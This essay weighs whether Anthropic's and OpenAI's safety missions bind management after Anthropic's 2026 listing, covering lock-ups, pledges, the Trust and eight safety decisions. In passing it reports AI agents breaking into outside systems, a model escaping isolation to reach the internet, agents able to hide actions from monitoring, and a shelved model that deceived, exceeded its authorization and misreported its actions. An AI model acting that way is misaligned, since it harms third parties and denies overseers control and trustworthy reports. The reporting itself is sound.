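Before the listing, Anthropic controlled when its employees could sell their shares for cash. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, the company offered in 2025 to buy up to 20 percent of the shares of anyone with at least two years' service. The offer used the price of the last funding round and was capped at $2 million a person. The market now sets the price, and a lock-up agreement bars insiders, including employees, from selling for a fixed period after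 the IPO.

Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. The table combines the calendar in *Anthropic Aktie* with the schedule in Financial Express's *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* and leaves out the smaller stages that follow each set of results.

| Date | Most shares that become free to sell | Main sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 316 million | Employees and directors other than the founders, up to 10% of their holdings |
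| 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February | 1.3 billion in total | Mainly holders of less than 0.5% of the company |
| Shortly after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion | Probably includes another 35% of employees' holdings |
| Shortly after first-quarter results, or 17 May 2027 at the latest | 3.0 billion | Includes up to 29% of the founders' holdings |
| Shortly after third-quarter results, or 18 November 2027 at the latest | 1.9 billion | Founders and holders of more than 0.5% |

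These are upper limits, and nobody has to sell. But so few of the company's shares trade publicly that even moderate selling could push the price down. On 20 November the stock fell 8.5 percent amid fears of insider selling, which Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* described that morning. Technology stocks were also falling across Asia and the United States. Employees could therefore lose a lot of money even in a month when Anthropic made no safety decision, and managers might hesitate to make one that could add to the loss.

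Pressure over safety should be strongest in the weeks before many insiders can sell, because a fall in price then costs them money they were about to receive. Three periods stand out:

- **Early 2027.** Employees should get their first large opportunity to sell after the annual results, which one market strategist expects in January. Anthropic also plans to decide in January whether it has made enough progress on safety to start training its next model. A longer delay could come days before employees sell.
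- **April to mid-May 2027.** This is the largest release, and the founders can sell for the first time since the IPO. If a founder with 243 million shares sold the permitted 29 percent, a drop from $100 to $80 would reduce the proceeds by about $1.4 billion.
- **Autumn 2027.** The founders' remaining shares become free to sell by 18 November.

After the early windows, most employees must sell through a 10b5-1 plan, which sets the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, as Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains. Many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling, so they cannot sell as soon as they hear bad news. This slows a rush to sell after a safety announcement, but it also leaves employees holding the shares while the price drops, and they can still complain or quit.

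One advantage of the plans for safety is that managers can talk more freely about sensitive matters, such as a finding that a new model is dangerous, if employees cannot trade on what they hear. OpenAI's board might have kept more support in 2023 if it had told the staff its reasons for removing Sam Altman.

OpenAI's employees still depend on private share sales that the company arranges. Pressure will probably build around each sale, as it did in 2023. Altman's decision to postpone the IPO makes those sales more important to employees who need cash.

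### What a 20 percent fall costs

The table shows how a fall in the share price from $100 to $80 would affect a founder with 243 million shares, before and after the founder gives away 80 percent of them, as the founders have pledged to do. It also shows the effect on a hypothetical employee with 100,000 shares who gives away half. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share a newer employee pledges.

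| Holding | Value at $100 | Value at $80 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder, before giving | $24.3 billion | $19.4 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Founder's own part, after giving 80% | $4.9 billion | $3.9 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Charities' part of the founder's shares | $19.4 billion | $15.6 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Employee, before giving | $10 million | $8 million | $2 million |
| Employee's own part, after giving half | $5 million | $4 million | $1 million |
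| Charities' part, with the company's match | $20 million | $16 million | $4 million |

The pledge cuts the founder's personal loss by four-fifths. Whether it makes a cautious decision easier depends on how much the founder cares about the charities:

loss that counts = fall in price × (shares kept + *w* × shares for charity)

Here *w* is how much the person values a charitable dollar relative to a dollar of their own. A founder who doesn't care about the charities has a *w* of 0 and counts a loss of $1 billion, while one with a *w* of 1 counts a loss of $4.9 billion, the same as before the pledge. A generous founder who believes the money will save lives may therefore feel nearly as much pressure to protect the share price as a greedy one who has pledged nothing.

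The match strengthens this effect for employees. For each share a longer-serving employee gives away, charity receives four. If such an employee values a dollar for charity at more than 25 cents of their own money, the pledge increases the loss that matters to them when the share price falls, however many shares they give. For newer employees the threshold is 50 cents. About half of the staff take part in the program, and they may include many of the people who care most about safety.

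Still, the pledge probably does weaken the founders' financial incentive, since it is easier to give up revenue for a colleague's safety concern when most of the gain would have gone to strangers. But a founder worth $4.9 billion could buy almost anything that one worth $24.3 billion could, so personal spending was probably never the main pressure. The founders would have more reason to fear losing engineers whose shares had fallen, and the pledge doesn't reduce that risk.

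The founders' pledges are not binding. Canelakes quotes the S-1, which calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Until a founder transfers the shares, the founder owns them and bears the full $4.9 billion loss. According to *Anthropic Aktie*, Dario Amodei sold 3.4 million shares, 1.4 percent of his holding, in the IPO for about $280 million.

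### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares directly into a fund for public purposes. These shares make up 5 percent of the fully diluted total and were worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers harmed by AI. Together, the fund, the founders' pledge and the employee program bring the shares set aside for the public to roughly 20 percent of the company, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

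The Fund gives nobody outside Anthropic a say in Anthropic's decisions. It is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, and by Mowshowitz's reading its shares carry no voting rights. It has no known power to object to a dangerous release. Anthropic has promised to say more about how the Fund will work.

Its terms give a well-meaning director a new reason to want a higher share price. The board may add another 2 percent of the company for every 50 percent increase in Anthropic's value above a baseline. If that baseline is the $83 offer price, as Canelakes reports from TechCrunch, the board could make the first addition at $124.50 a share, when it would be worth about $42 billion. The stock came within about 1 percent of that price on 3 December. If the finished model were ready while the shares stood at $120, a director could sincerely believe that releasing it would earn $42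 billion for displaced workers, and that a delay might lose that money.

The OpenAI Foundation's warrant gives it a similar incentive, but pays off only if the share price rises more than tenfold. Anthropic's first trigger is much closer, though the board can decline to add the shares.

TechCrunch estimated that the charitable stake in the company, made up of the Fund, employees' pledges and the company's match, was worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. On that estimate, a fall from $100 to $80 would reduce its value by about $33 billion, and the founders' pledged shares would lose another $27 billion. If withholding a model could cause such a fall, whoever decided on its release would have to weigh about $60 billion in lost donations against the model's danger.

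Anthropic and its founders could remove much of this pressure if the Fund and the charities sold their shares soon after they were free to and bought a mix of other investments. A fall in Anthropic's share price would then cost them little. But charities that sold would give up the shareholder rights they could have used to press for caution.

### Trustees without shares, directors with them

Unlike the founders and employees, the Trust's members would lose no money if the share price fell 20 percent, so they can decide whether to replace a director without thinking about their own wealth.

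However, the Trust's financial independence does not automatically extend to the directors it elects, who vote on the company's decisions and may own shares. Chris Liddell, who sits on the safety and risk committee, bought about $3.5 million of stock at the offer price on 20 November, according to MarketBeat's first alert. The alert was generated automatically and gives inconsistent figures for his total holding, so the $3.5 million figure is uncertain. If it is right, a 20 percent fall from the offer price would cost him about $700,000, though he may well be rich enough that a loss of that size would not matter to him.

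Trustees with no money at stake would also have to think about the staff. If 1,000 engineers threatened to leave because a delay had lowered the share price, a conscientious trustee might worry that Anthropic would have too few people left for its safety work, or that the engineers would join a less careful rival. The Trust could reduce that risk by making sure, before any dispute, that the directors it elects know what they would tell employees and who could run the company if Amodei left.

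## What the companies did when safety cost money

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each made several decisions in which safety and money appeared to conflict. These decisions give some evidence on whether anyone other than management can make either company accept a loss. Nearly all of them came before Anthropic's listing, so they cannot show how public shareholders affect Anthropic's choices.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

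Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company assesses and limits the dangers of its models. It used to include a pledge to pause development if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic removed that pledge on 24 February 2026, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a Substack article by itbb. The new version includes a roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but nonbinding, regular Risk Reports, and outside review in some cases. Anthropic also turned some of its old safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

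Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". This is a serious argument, because if Anthropic stops and less careful companies don't, those companies will build the most capable models. But a pledge to pause is hardest to keep when rivals are close behind or ahead, so Anthropic dropped it for the situation in which it would have mattered. In the same month, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. No public evidence links the two events, though investors had reason to welcome the change.

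Under earlier versions of the policy, the board approved changes in consultation with the Trust. The trustees' February advice is not public, and no trustee has publicly objected. Outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees let the pledge go because they agreed with Kaplan that it was unwise, or whether the change went ahead even though they disagreed.

The new policy does require the Trust's approval in one situation. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. But if Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly because other companies' models already pose the same danger, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The trustees can therefore reject this argument, which is quite similar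 to Kaplan's reason for dropping the pledge, when Anthropic applies it to a particular model.

That power is weaker than the Trust's right to elect directors, because it comes from a policy that Anthropic has already rewritten once this year. Sharma also asks who would make sure that management obtained the approval. Outside shareholders probably could not, because to enforce the trust agreement they must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year and keep them until the lawsuit ends. The agreement also may not cover the policy.

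The February rewrite is the clearest evidence against a binding mission at Anthropic. The company removed a written rule that could have forced it to fall behind its competitors.

### The terms the Pentagon wanted

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. Amodei did not back down, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

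The government relied on two statutes, and Anthropic went to two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic under a statute that defines a supply chain risk as an adversary that might sabotage or subvert government systems. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a broader statute. It covers "any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology's operation, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

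The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a lawful task when commanders needed it. It also rejected the claim that the government was punishing Anthropic for its views on AI safety, finding that the exclusion followed from the contract terms Anthropic had refused. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had read the word "manipulate" too broadly.

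The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. It does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, which earned that much in a little over two days at its pace in the first half of 2026. Losing contractors' business could cost much more, and in February nobody could know how far the government would go. Investors do not seem to have been frightened. By June they valued Anthropic at $965 billion, about two and a half times the February figure, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

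A company might refuse such terms to protect its reputation with customers and staff. Anthropic also argued that current models are too unreliable to select targets without human involvement, and any supplier would worry about its product choosing the wrong target. Still, a company that cared only about revenue would probably have sought a compromise once the government threatened its business with every defense contractor. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's managers will accept a loss on principle.

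Amodei wanted to refuse, and the published accounts describe no role for the Trust in the decision, so the refusal is not evidence that anyone could have forced it. The Trust's power would have mattered if Amodei had wanted to sign and the directors it elects had stopped him.

### Pauses after the break-ins

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI announced on 18 August that the pause had lasted two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

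On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests. A month later, it said it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found flaws that let them escape isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed those flaws and resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred.

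The fixes may not be complete. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

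Any company whose software had just broken into other people's computers would have reason to stop and investigate. It would face lawsuits and official inquiries, and a second break-in during the same training run would be very hard to defend. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

These pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether a mission binds the company. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company with a binding mission would pause after such an incident 95 percent of the time, and a company without one 85 percent of the time. An observer who started at even odds that the mission binds should then move only to about 1.12 to one (95 ÷ 85).

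OpenAI had a written rule that may have applied. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development as well if the capability is "Critical". In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The rule leaves managers less discretion than a general promise would. But OpenAI wrote the framework and revised it in April 2025, and Anthropic's February rewrite shows how easily a company can change such a document.

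News reports attribute OpenAI's pauses to the company and do not mention the Safety and Security Committee. The committee has the authority to demand safeguards during development, so it may have pressed for the pauses in private. There is also no public sign that Anthropic's trustees asked for its summer pause.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was supposed to need less human help with tasks than GPT-6 Astra, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the launch. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing press reports, says internal tests had found more deceptive behavior than in the previous version, and that the model did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi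 Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some respects but fell short on staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done.

OpenAI was about to hold its developer conference and was asking private investors for $30 billion. To impress them, it could have released the model with a warning, and it deserves some credit for not doing so.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 probably cost OpenAI less than one might expect, because the company went on selling GPT-6 Astra, which was only a few weeks old. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). If GPT-6.1 had been due in mid-October, customers waited about a month longer for a better model. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost.

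The replacement was no less dangerous. OpenAI rates it Critical in cybersecurity, and it is the company's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI tightened its monitoring and filters in response.

Commercial judgment alone could explain OpenAI's decision. A business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts needs to know what the agent did, so the faults that made the model fail its safety tests also made it a worse product. The decision would be more informative if the model had appealed to customers and endangered only other people. Jain described the decision as the company's own, and no report describes a vote by the Foundation or an order from its committee.

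### "As long as is necessary"

On listing day, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Hindustan Times. He made no exception for competitors refusing to wait.

In June, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Amodei went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models. In the S-1, however, Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Mowshowitz took the filing to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would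 take other steps only if its rivals did too.

Anthropic can hold both positions as long as the listing-day promise covers only its own models. But Amodei did not name a test that a model must pass before he has "confidence" in it, or a body that must agree.

Eleven days later he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), announcing that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it behaves as its developers intend. He called six weeks "very substantial" in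 a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Together they make up roughly 3 percent of its staff. The company is also testing a rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making the next one more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

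Stopping all training, research and internal use for six weeks would idle about $5.4 billion of computing capacity, on the assumptions used earlier for a six-month halt. Anthropic's delay should cost far less, because the company postponed only one model's pretraining and kept smaller research going. Most of the lost sales would come later, when the finished model reached customers six weeks late. Those losses could still hurt the company, because models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of its revenue in a recent quarter.

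Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues against taking the delay at face value. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before the IPO, so the models that currently bring in money arrived on schedule. The company had also told investors in the S-1 that it had recently delayed pretraining "for more than a month".

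That last point partly supports Anthropic. A false statement in a prospectus could expose the company to lawsuits, so it very likely did move the date. But the point also means that Anthropic chose the delay before it had public shareholders, so the announcement on 30 November was not a response to the pressures of a listing. Anthropic's decision in January on whether to wait longer will be the first in this series made after the listing.

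Tech Trenches also describes a longer delay that attracted less attention. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This may have been Anthropic's most expensive safety decision of the year. But Amodei was judging his own company, and Anthropic could have had other reasons for the delay. It might have been liable if criminals had used Mythos for cyberattacks, and it had too little computing power to serve all its existing customers.

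### The decisions compared

Judging by the public record, management made or announced the decision in each of the eight cases below. The Trust may have advised on the February rewrite, but there is no account of the Trust, the Foundation or OpenAI's committee playing a decisive role in any of them.

| Decision | Cost to the company | Other possible motives | Latest known position | What it is evidence of |
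|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge | None; it avoided a possible future cost | Competition, fundraising | Revised policy in use in October | The old pledge did not bind |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | Part of a lead of several months | Liability, scarce computing power | Mythos 5.2 released on 9 November | Voluntary restraint |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | A $200 million contract and some contractors' business | Reputation, unreliable models | Exclusion upheld in September; company considering further review | Voluntary restraint, the strongest case |
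| Anthropic pauses some training in summer | Several weeks of some training | Legal exposure after break-ins | Followed by the delay to its next model | Voluntary restraint |
| Anthropic delays its next model | At least six weeks | Theft of the model, influence on new laws | Start due in January, with a longer delay possible | Voluntary restraint |
| OpenAI pauses some training in August | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | Legal exposure after Hugging Face | Largest run resumed on 28 August | Restraint, perhaps under its own rule |
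| OpenAI pauses again in September | 11 days | Legal exposure, fear of another escape | Resumed on 1 October; evaluators had not verified later fixes | Voluntary restraint |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | An October launch | Faults that customers would dislike | GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November | Voluntary restraint |

### Self-interest or the people in charge

A skeptic can explain nearly all of this without appealing to either company's mission. Both companies had let their models break into other organizations' systems, so both had legal and reputational reasons to slow down. They also made similar moves at about the same time, which reduced the competitive disadvantage to each. Hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call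 for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Politics may have contributed too. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that Anthropic published its proposals for legislation as it prepared for Democrats to take control of Congress in January. A company that has already adopted a mild version of a rule is well placed to help write the final one. The article also reports that both companies kept releasing frontier models and said they meant to slow down rather than stop.

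This explanation fits the pauses and GPT-6.1 well. It fits less well with the Pentagon dispute, where Anthropic's position put it in conflict with its own government, and with Mythos, if Amodei's account of the lost lead is right.

On a favorable reading, a governance structure can succeed without ever overruling anyone. It can attract managers who take the mission seriously, discourage those who don't, and make it pointless to propose a reckless release that the directors would reject. Amodei claims that Anthropic has given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission at many points. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it in the near term, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

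This reading gives the Trust too much credit for Anthropic's current managers. The founders had run the company for about two years before they created the Trust, so the Trust did not select them. Their own convictions, which also led them to create the Trust, better explain their restraint over the Pentagon contract. The Trust might matter more when someone has to choose their successors. It may also influence what Amodei proposes to the board, but the February rewrite shows that he and his colleagues could still propose a major loosening of the rules and get it approved.

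OpenAI's structure gives the favorable reading a little more support. Its Safety and Security Committee has formally asked the company to delay two models, and managers may prepare more carefully for review by a committee that can stop a release. But the two companies have quite different structures and paused for similar reasons within weeks of each other, which suggests that the break-ins mattered more than who elects the directors.

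According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents Anthropic's new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He argues that a single company that ignored voluntary limits could endanger the public, so he proposes a regulator that could block training or release, which would make restraint binding on Anthropic too.

### Has either body overruled management?

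No public record shows the Trust overruling Anthropic's management. The trustees have elected directors and chosen their own successors, but they have not publicly removed a director over safety or refused to approve a Risk Report.

The Foundation has come closer to overruling management through the two delays that its safety committee requested. But the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, recalled no resistance from managers when he testified at the Musk trial in the spring. Both requests therefore came before the summer's pauses and before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. The nonprofit's earlier board overruled management when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, but it took him back within days. In May 2025, state attorneys general, rather than the nonprofit, pushed OpenAI to change its restructuring plan.

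A refusal could also have happened in private. Sharma recommends that companies specify who can impose a pause and who can override it, and that they record the reasons for any override before the model's release. He also recommends that the finance chief estimate what a 90-day delay would cost before the board approves a launch. If Anthropic or OpenAI published even a summary of such records, outsiders could learn about a refusal without waiting for court testimony, which is how they learned about Kolter's two requests.

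## Events that would show whether the missions bind

So far, decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI are better evidence about the managers who made them than about the bodies meant to restrain those managers. Future decisions could be more informative, partly because Anthropic must now report changes to its board and charter within days. Deciding in advance what would count as evidence helps, because people who already know a decision's outcome can easily make the decision look principled or cynical.

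### Four conditions

An event is good evidence about whether a mission binds if it meets four conditions:

- The decision costs the company real money.
- A body other than management makes it.
- A public record shows what that body decided and what management wanted.
- No commercial explanation fits equally well.

Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Her view appears in Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly AI-written version of a story carried by CTV News. Public benefit corporations that are already listed offer little guidance, because their missions seldom cost them sales. For example, the eyewear maker Warby Parker names access to products that promote eye health as its public benefit, according to CNA, so it can serve its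 mission by selling more glasses. An AI company that held back a finished model for the sake of its mission would give up sales.

Anthropic's filing warns investors about such costs. It says the company's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times. The mention of the long term is unusual, since most companies defend caution as eventually profitable. But the warning is not evidence that the mission binds, because Anthropic gave up nothing by issuing it and it helps protect the company from lawsuits.

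Managers sit on most of the bodies involved, so the second condition needs a standard for independence. A body is independent enough if most of its members don't work for the company and managers can't remove them over the decision. Anthropic's Trust and the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's Foundation both qualify. A vote of Anthropic's board would meet the condition if the Trust's directors outvoted Dario and Daniela Amodei, but not if the Amodeis were on the winning side.

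Even a real use of power can be poorly documented. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust now held a majority of the board. R&D World's *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026) noted that the company had publicly attributed only three of the seven seats to the Trust and had not identified the fourth. If the board had split over a model that month, outsiders could not have told whether the Trust's side had won, even if they knew how every director had voted.

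An observer can check for a commercial explanation by asking what a careful company without a mission would have done. The Trust's choice of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug maker Novartis, does not show that the mission binds, because a company expanding into health care would have wanted him on its board anyway. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra does not show it either, because customers would have disliked the model's faults.

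### How far one event should move an observer

For an observer who starts at even odds, the earlier rule for updating can be written in probabilities:

probability after the event = chance if it binds ÷ (chance if it binds + chance if it doesn't)

If the event doesn't happen within the year, the observer instead uses the chances that it wouldn't happen. All the chances in this table are invented.

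| Case | Chance in a year if the mission binds | Chance if it doesn't | Probability that it binds, after the event | After a year without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A committee stops a profitable release that management wanted | 0.30 | 0.03 | 91% | 42% |
| Management delays a model after a security failure | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% | 40% |
| A committee stops a release, but outsiders hear of only half of such cases | 0.15 | 0.015 | 91% | 46% |
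| A committee rarely has to act, because managers avoid a fight | 0.05 | 0.01 | 83% | 49% |

A veto moves the observer much further than a delay that an ordinary company would often choose too.

A quiet year is weak evidence that the mission does not bind. In the first case, it lowers the probability that the mission binds from 50 to 42 percent (0.70 ÷ 1.67). Three quiet years would lower it to 27 percent, but only if each year offered a similar chance of a conflict.

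If half of all vetoes stay private, a public veto is still just as persuasive, but a year without one is weaker evidence that the mission doesn't bind. Boards that keep their disputes private therefore make it harder for critics to draw conclusions from silence, but they also give up most of the evidence that could vindicate them.

A skeptic who initially gave the mission only a 10 percent chance of binding would reach about 53 percent after the first event, so reasonable people with different starting estimates could still disagree after a clear veto.

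Events with the same cause should count only once. If OpenAI's committee stopped a release and the Foundation's board confirmed the order a day later, an observer who treated these as two independent events would go from even odds that the mission binds to 99 percent. The board's confirmation would add little evidence, because most of its members would probably have backed the committee anyway.

### Ten events to watch

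In the next table, "strong" means the event is at least ten times as likely in one case as in the other, "moderate" means three to ten times, and "weak" means less than three times. These ratings are judgments and would change with the details of the event.

| Event | Evidence that the mission binds? | Strength | Where it would probably appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Trust elects or removes a director against the founders' known wishes | For | Strong | Anthropic's current report to the SEC |
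| The founders try to override the Trust and the employees refuse | For | Strong | A report of the vote, or the press if the plan fails earlier |
| The Trust refuses to approve a Risk Report and Anthropic holds the model back | For | Strong | A company statement or a later Risk Report |
| OpenAI's safety committee stops a profitable release that management wanted | For | Strong | Court testimony or OpenAI's report on its mission |
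| An attorney general enforces the 2025 commitments | For | Moderate | Court records, probably in San Francisco |
| Founders and employees override the Trust in order to release a model | Against | Strong | A current report and a changed charter or trust agreement |
| A charter amendment weakens the mission or the special shares | Against | Strong | A proxy or information statement, or the charter filed in Delaware |
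| A trustee or a Foundation director resigns in protest | Against | Moderate | A public letter, or a current report if a listed company's director resigns |
| One of the Trust's board seats stays empty for more than a year | Against | Weak | Anthropic's proxy statement |
| Management delays another model by its own choice | Neither | Close to none | The company's website |

The same event can mean different things depending on why it happened. Anthropic says the trustees should balance the public's interests with those of stockholders, so they could remove a director for missing meetings or for poor financial judgment. Such a removal would show that the Trust is independent, but not that the mission had overridden profit.

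An override of the Trust could favor safety if cautious founders used it against directors who wanted faster growth, though their restraint would still be voluntary. An override counts strongly against the mission only if the Trust's side was the one asking for caution.

If an attorney general won a court order against the Foundation, it would show that someone outside OpenAI could make the company keep its promises, and that the Foundation had failed to keep them by itself. The rating is moderate because an elected official may have other reasons to sue, and a settlement might require only more reports and training.

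Observers should also wait before judging any event on this list. The nonprofit's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 would have looked like strong evidence on the first day and much weaker evidence on the fifth, when the board agreed to take him back. A veto is more convincing if it still stands after employees, investors and partners have had time to fight it.

### Departures and empty seats

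Several seats have already changed hands or fallen empty, but such events can be hard to interpret. Two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, left the Trust in January 2026. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* describes this as the end of their terms, and the Trust's chair thanked them publicly. Nothing in that account suggests a protest, but trustees serve one-year terms, so an unhappy trustee can leave quietly when the term ends. A protest would be much clearer evidence if the trustee left mid-term and gave a reason.

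Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who joined the Trust that January, left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn. Trustees who hope to work for Anthropic have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even if they own no shares, though Cuéllar may have acted with complete independence. One such move is weak evidence against the Trust's independence, but two or three more would be hard to dismiss.

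CIOL also reports that trustees choose new members "in consultation with Anthropic". A public disagreement over a candidate would therefore be informative, particularly if the trustees appointed someone the company opposed.

Cuéllar's seat was still open in late October, which left the Trust with four members instead of five. If the trustees decide by simple majority, they could now split two to two over a director. A vacancy of a few months is normal for a body that recruits prominent people, but one that lasted through a serious dispute would be harder to explain.

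The empty seat on Anthropic's board matters more, because the Trust's directors are not a majority until it is filled. Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent and one of the Trust's directors, left the board on 22 May 2026, and the Trust had not filled its fourth seat by early October. If the seat is still empty on 22 May 2027, the Trust will have gone a full year without the majority that Anthropic presents as its main safeguard.

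The trustees may be taking their time, but management might also be able to block a candidate. According to a secondhand account by Head Topics, the Trust can appoint or remove the seventh director only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

If the account is right, the strength of the evidence depends on the seat. The Trust could fill the seventh seat only with someone the committee accepted, so that appointment would show little. But if the committee rejected the Trust's candidate for being too cautious about releasing models, the vacancy would be strong evidence that the mission does not bind. The Trust could fill one of its other three seats against the founders' wishes, and doing so would be strong evidence that the mission binds.

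### Where to look

Anthropic's SEC filings are free to read on the agency's website. OpenAI has fewer public filings while it stays private. The deadlines below assume Anthropic's financial year ends on 31 December.

| Document | When it appears | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Current report (Form 8-K) | Usually within four business days of an event | Directors who join or leave, charter changes, vote counts |
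| Proxy statement | Before a shareholder meeting | Who chose each director, committee members, proposed charter changes |
| Information statement | At least 20 days before a change that holders approved without asking others to vote | A change that the founders passed with their own votes |
| Annual report (Form 10-K) | Anthropic's first is due by 31 March 2027 | New or missing warnings about the mission, lawsuits, the current charter |
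| Insider trading report (Form 4) | Within two business days of a trade | Share sales and purchases by directors and executives |
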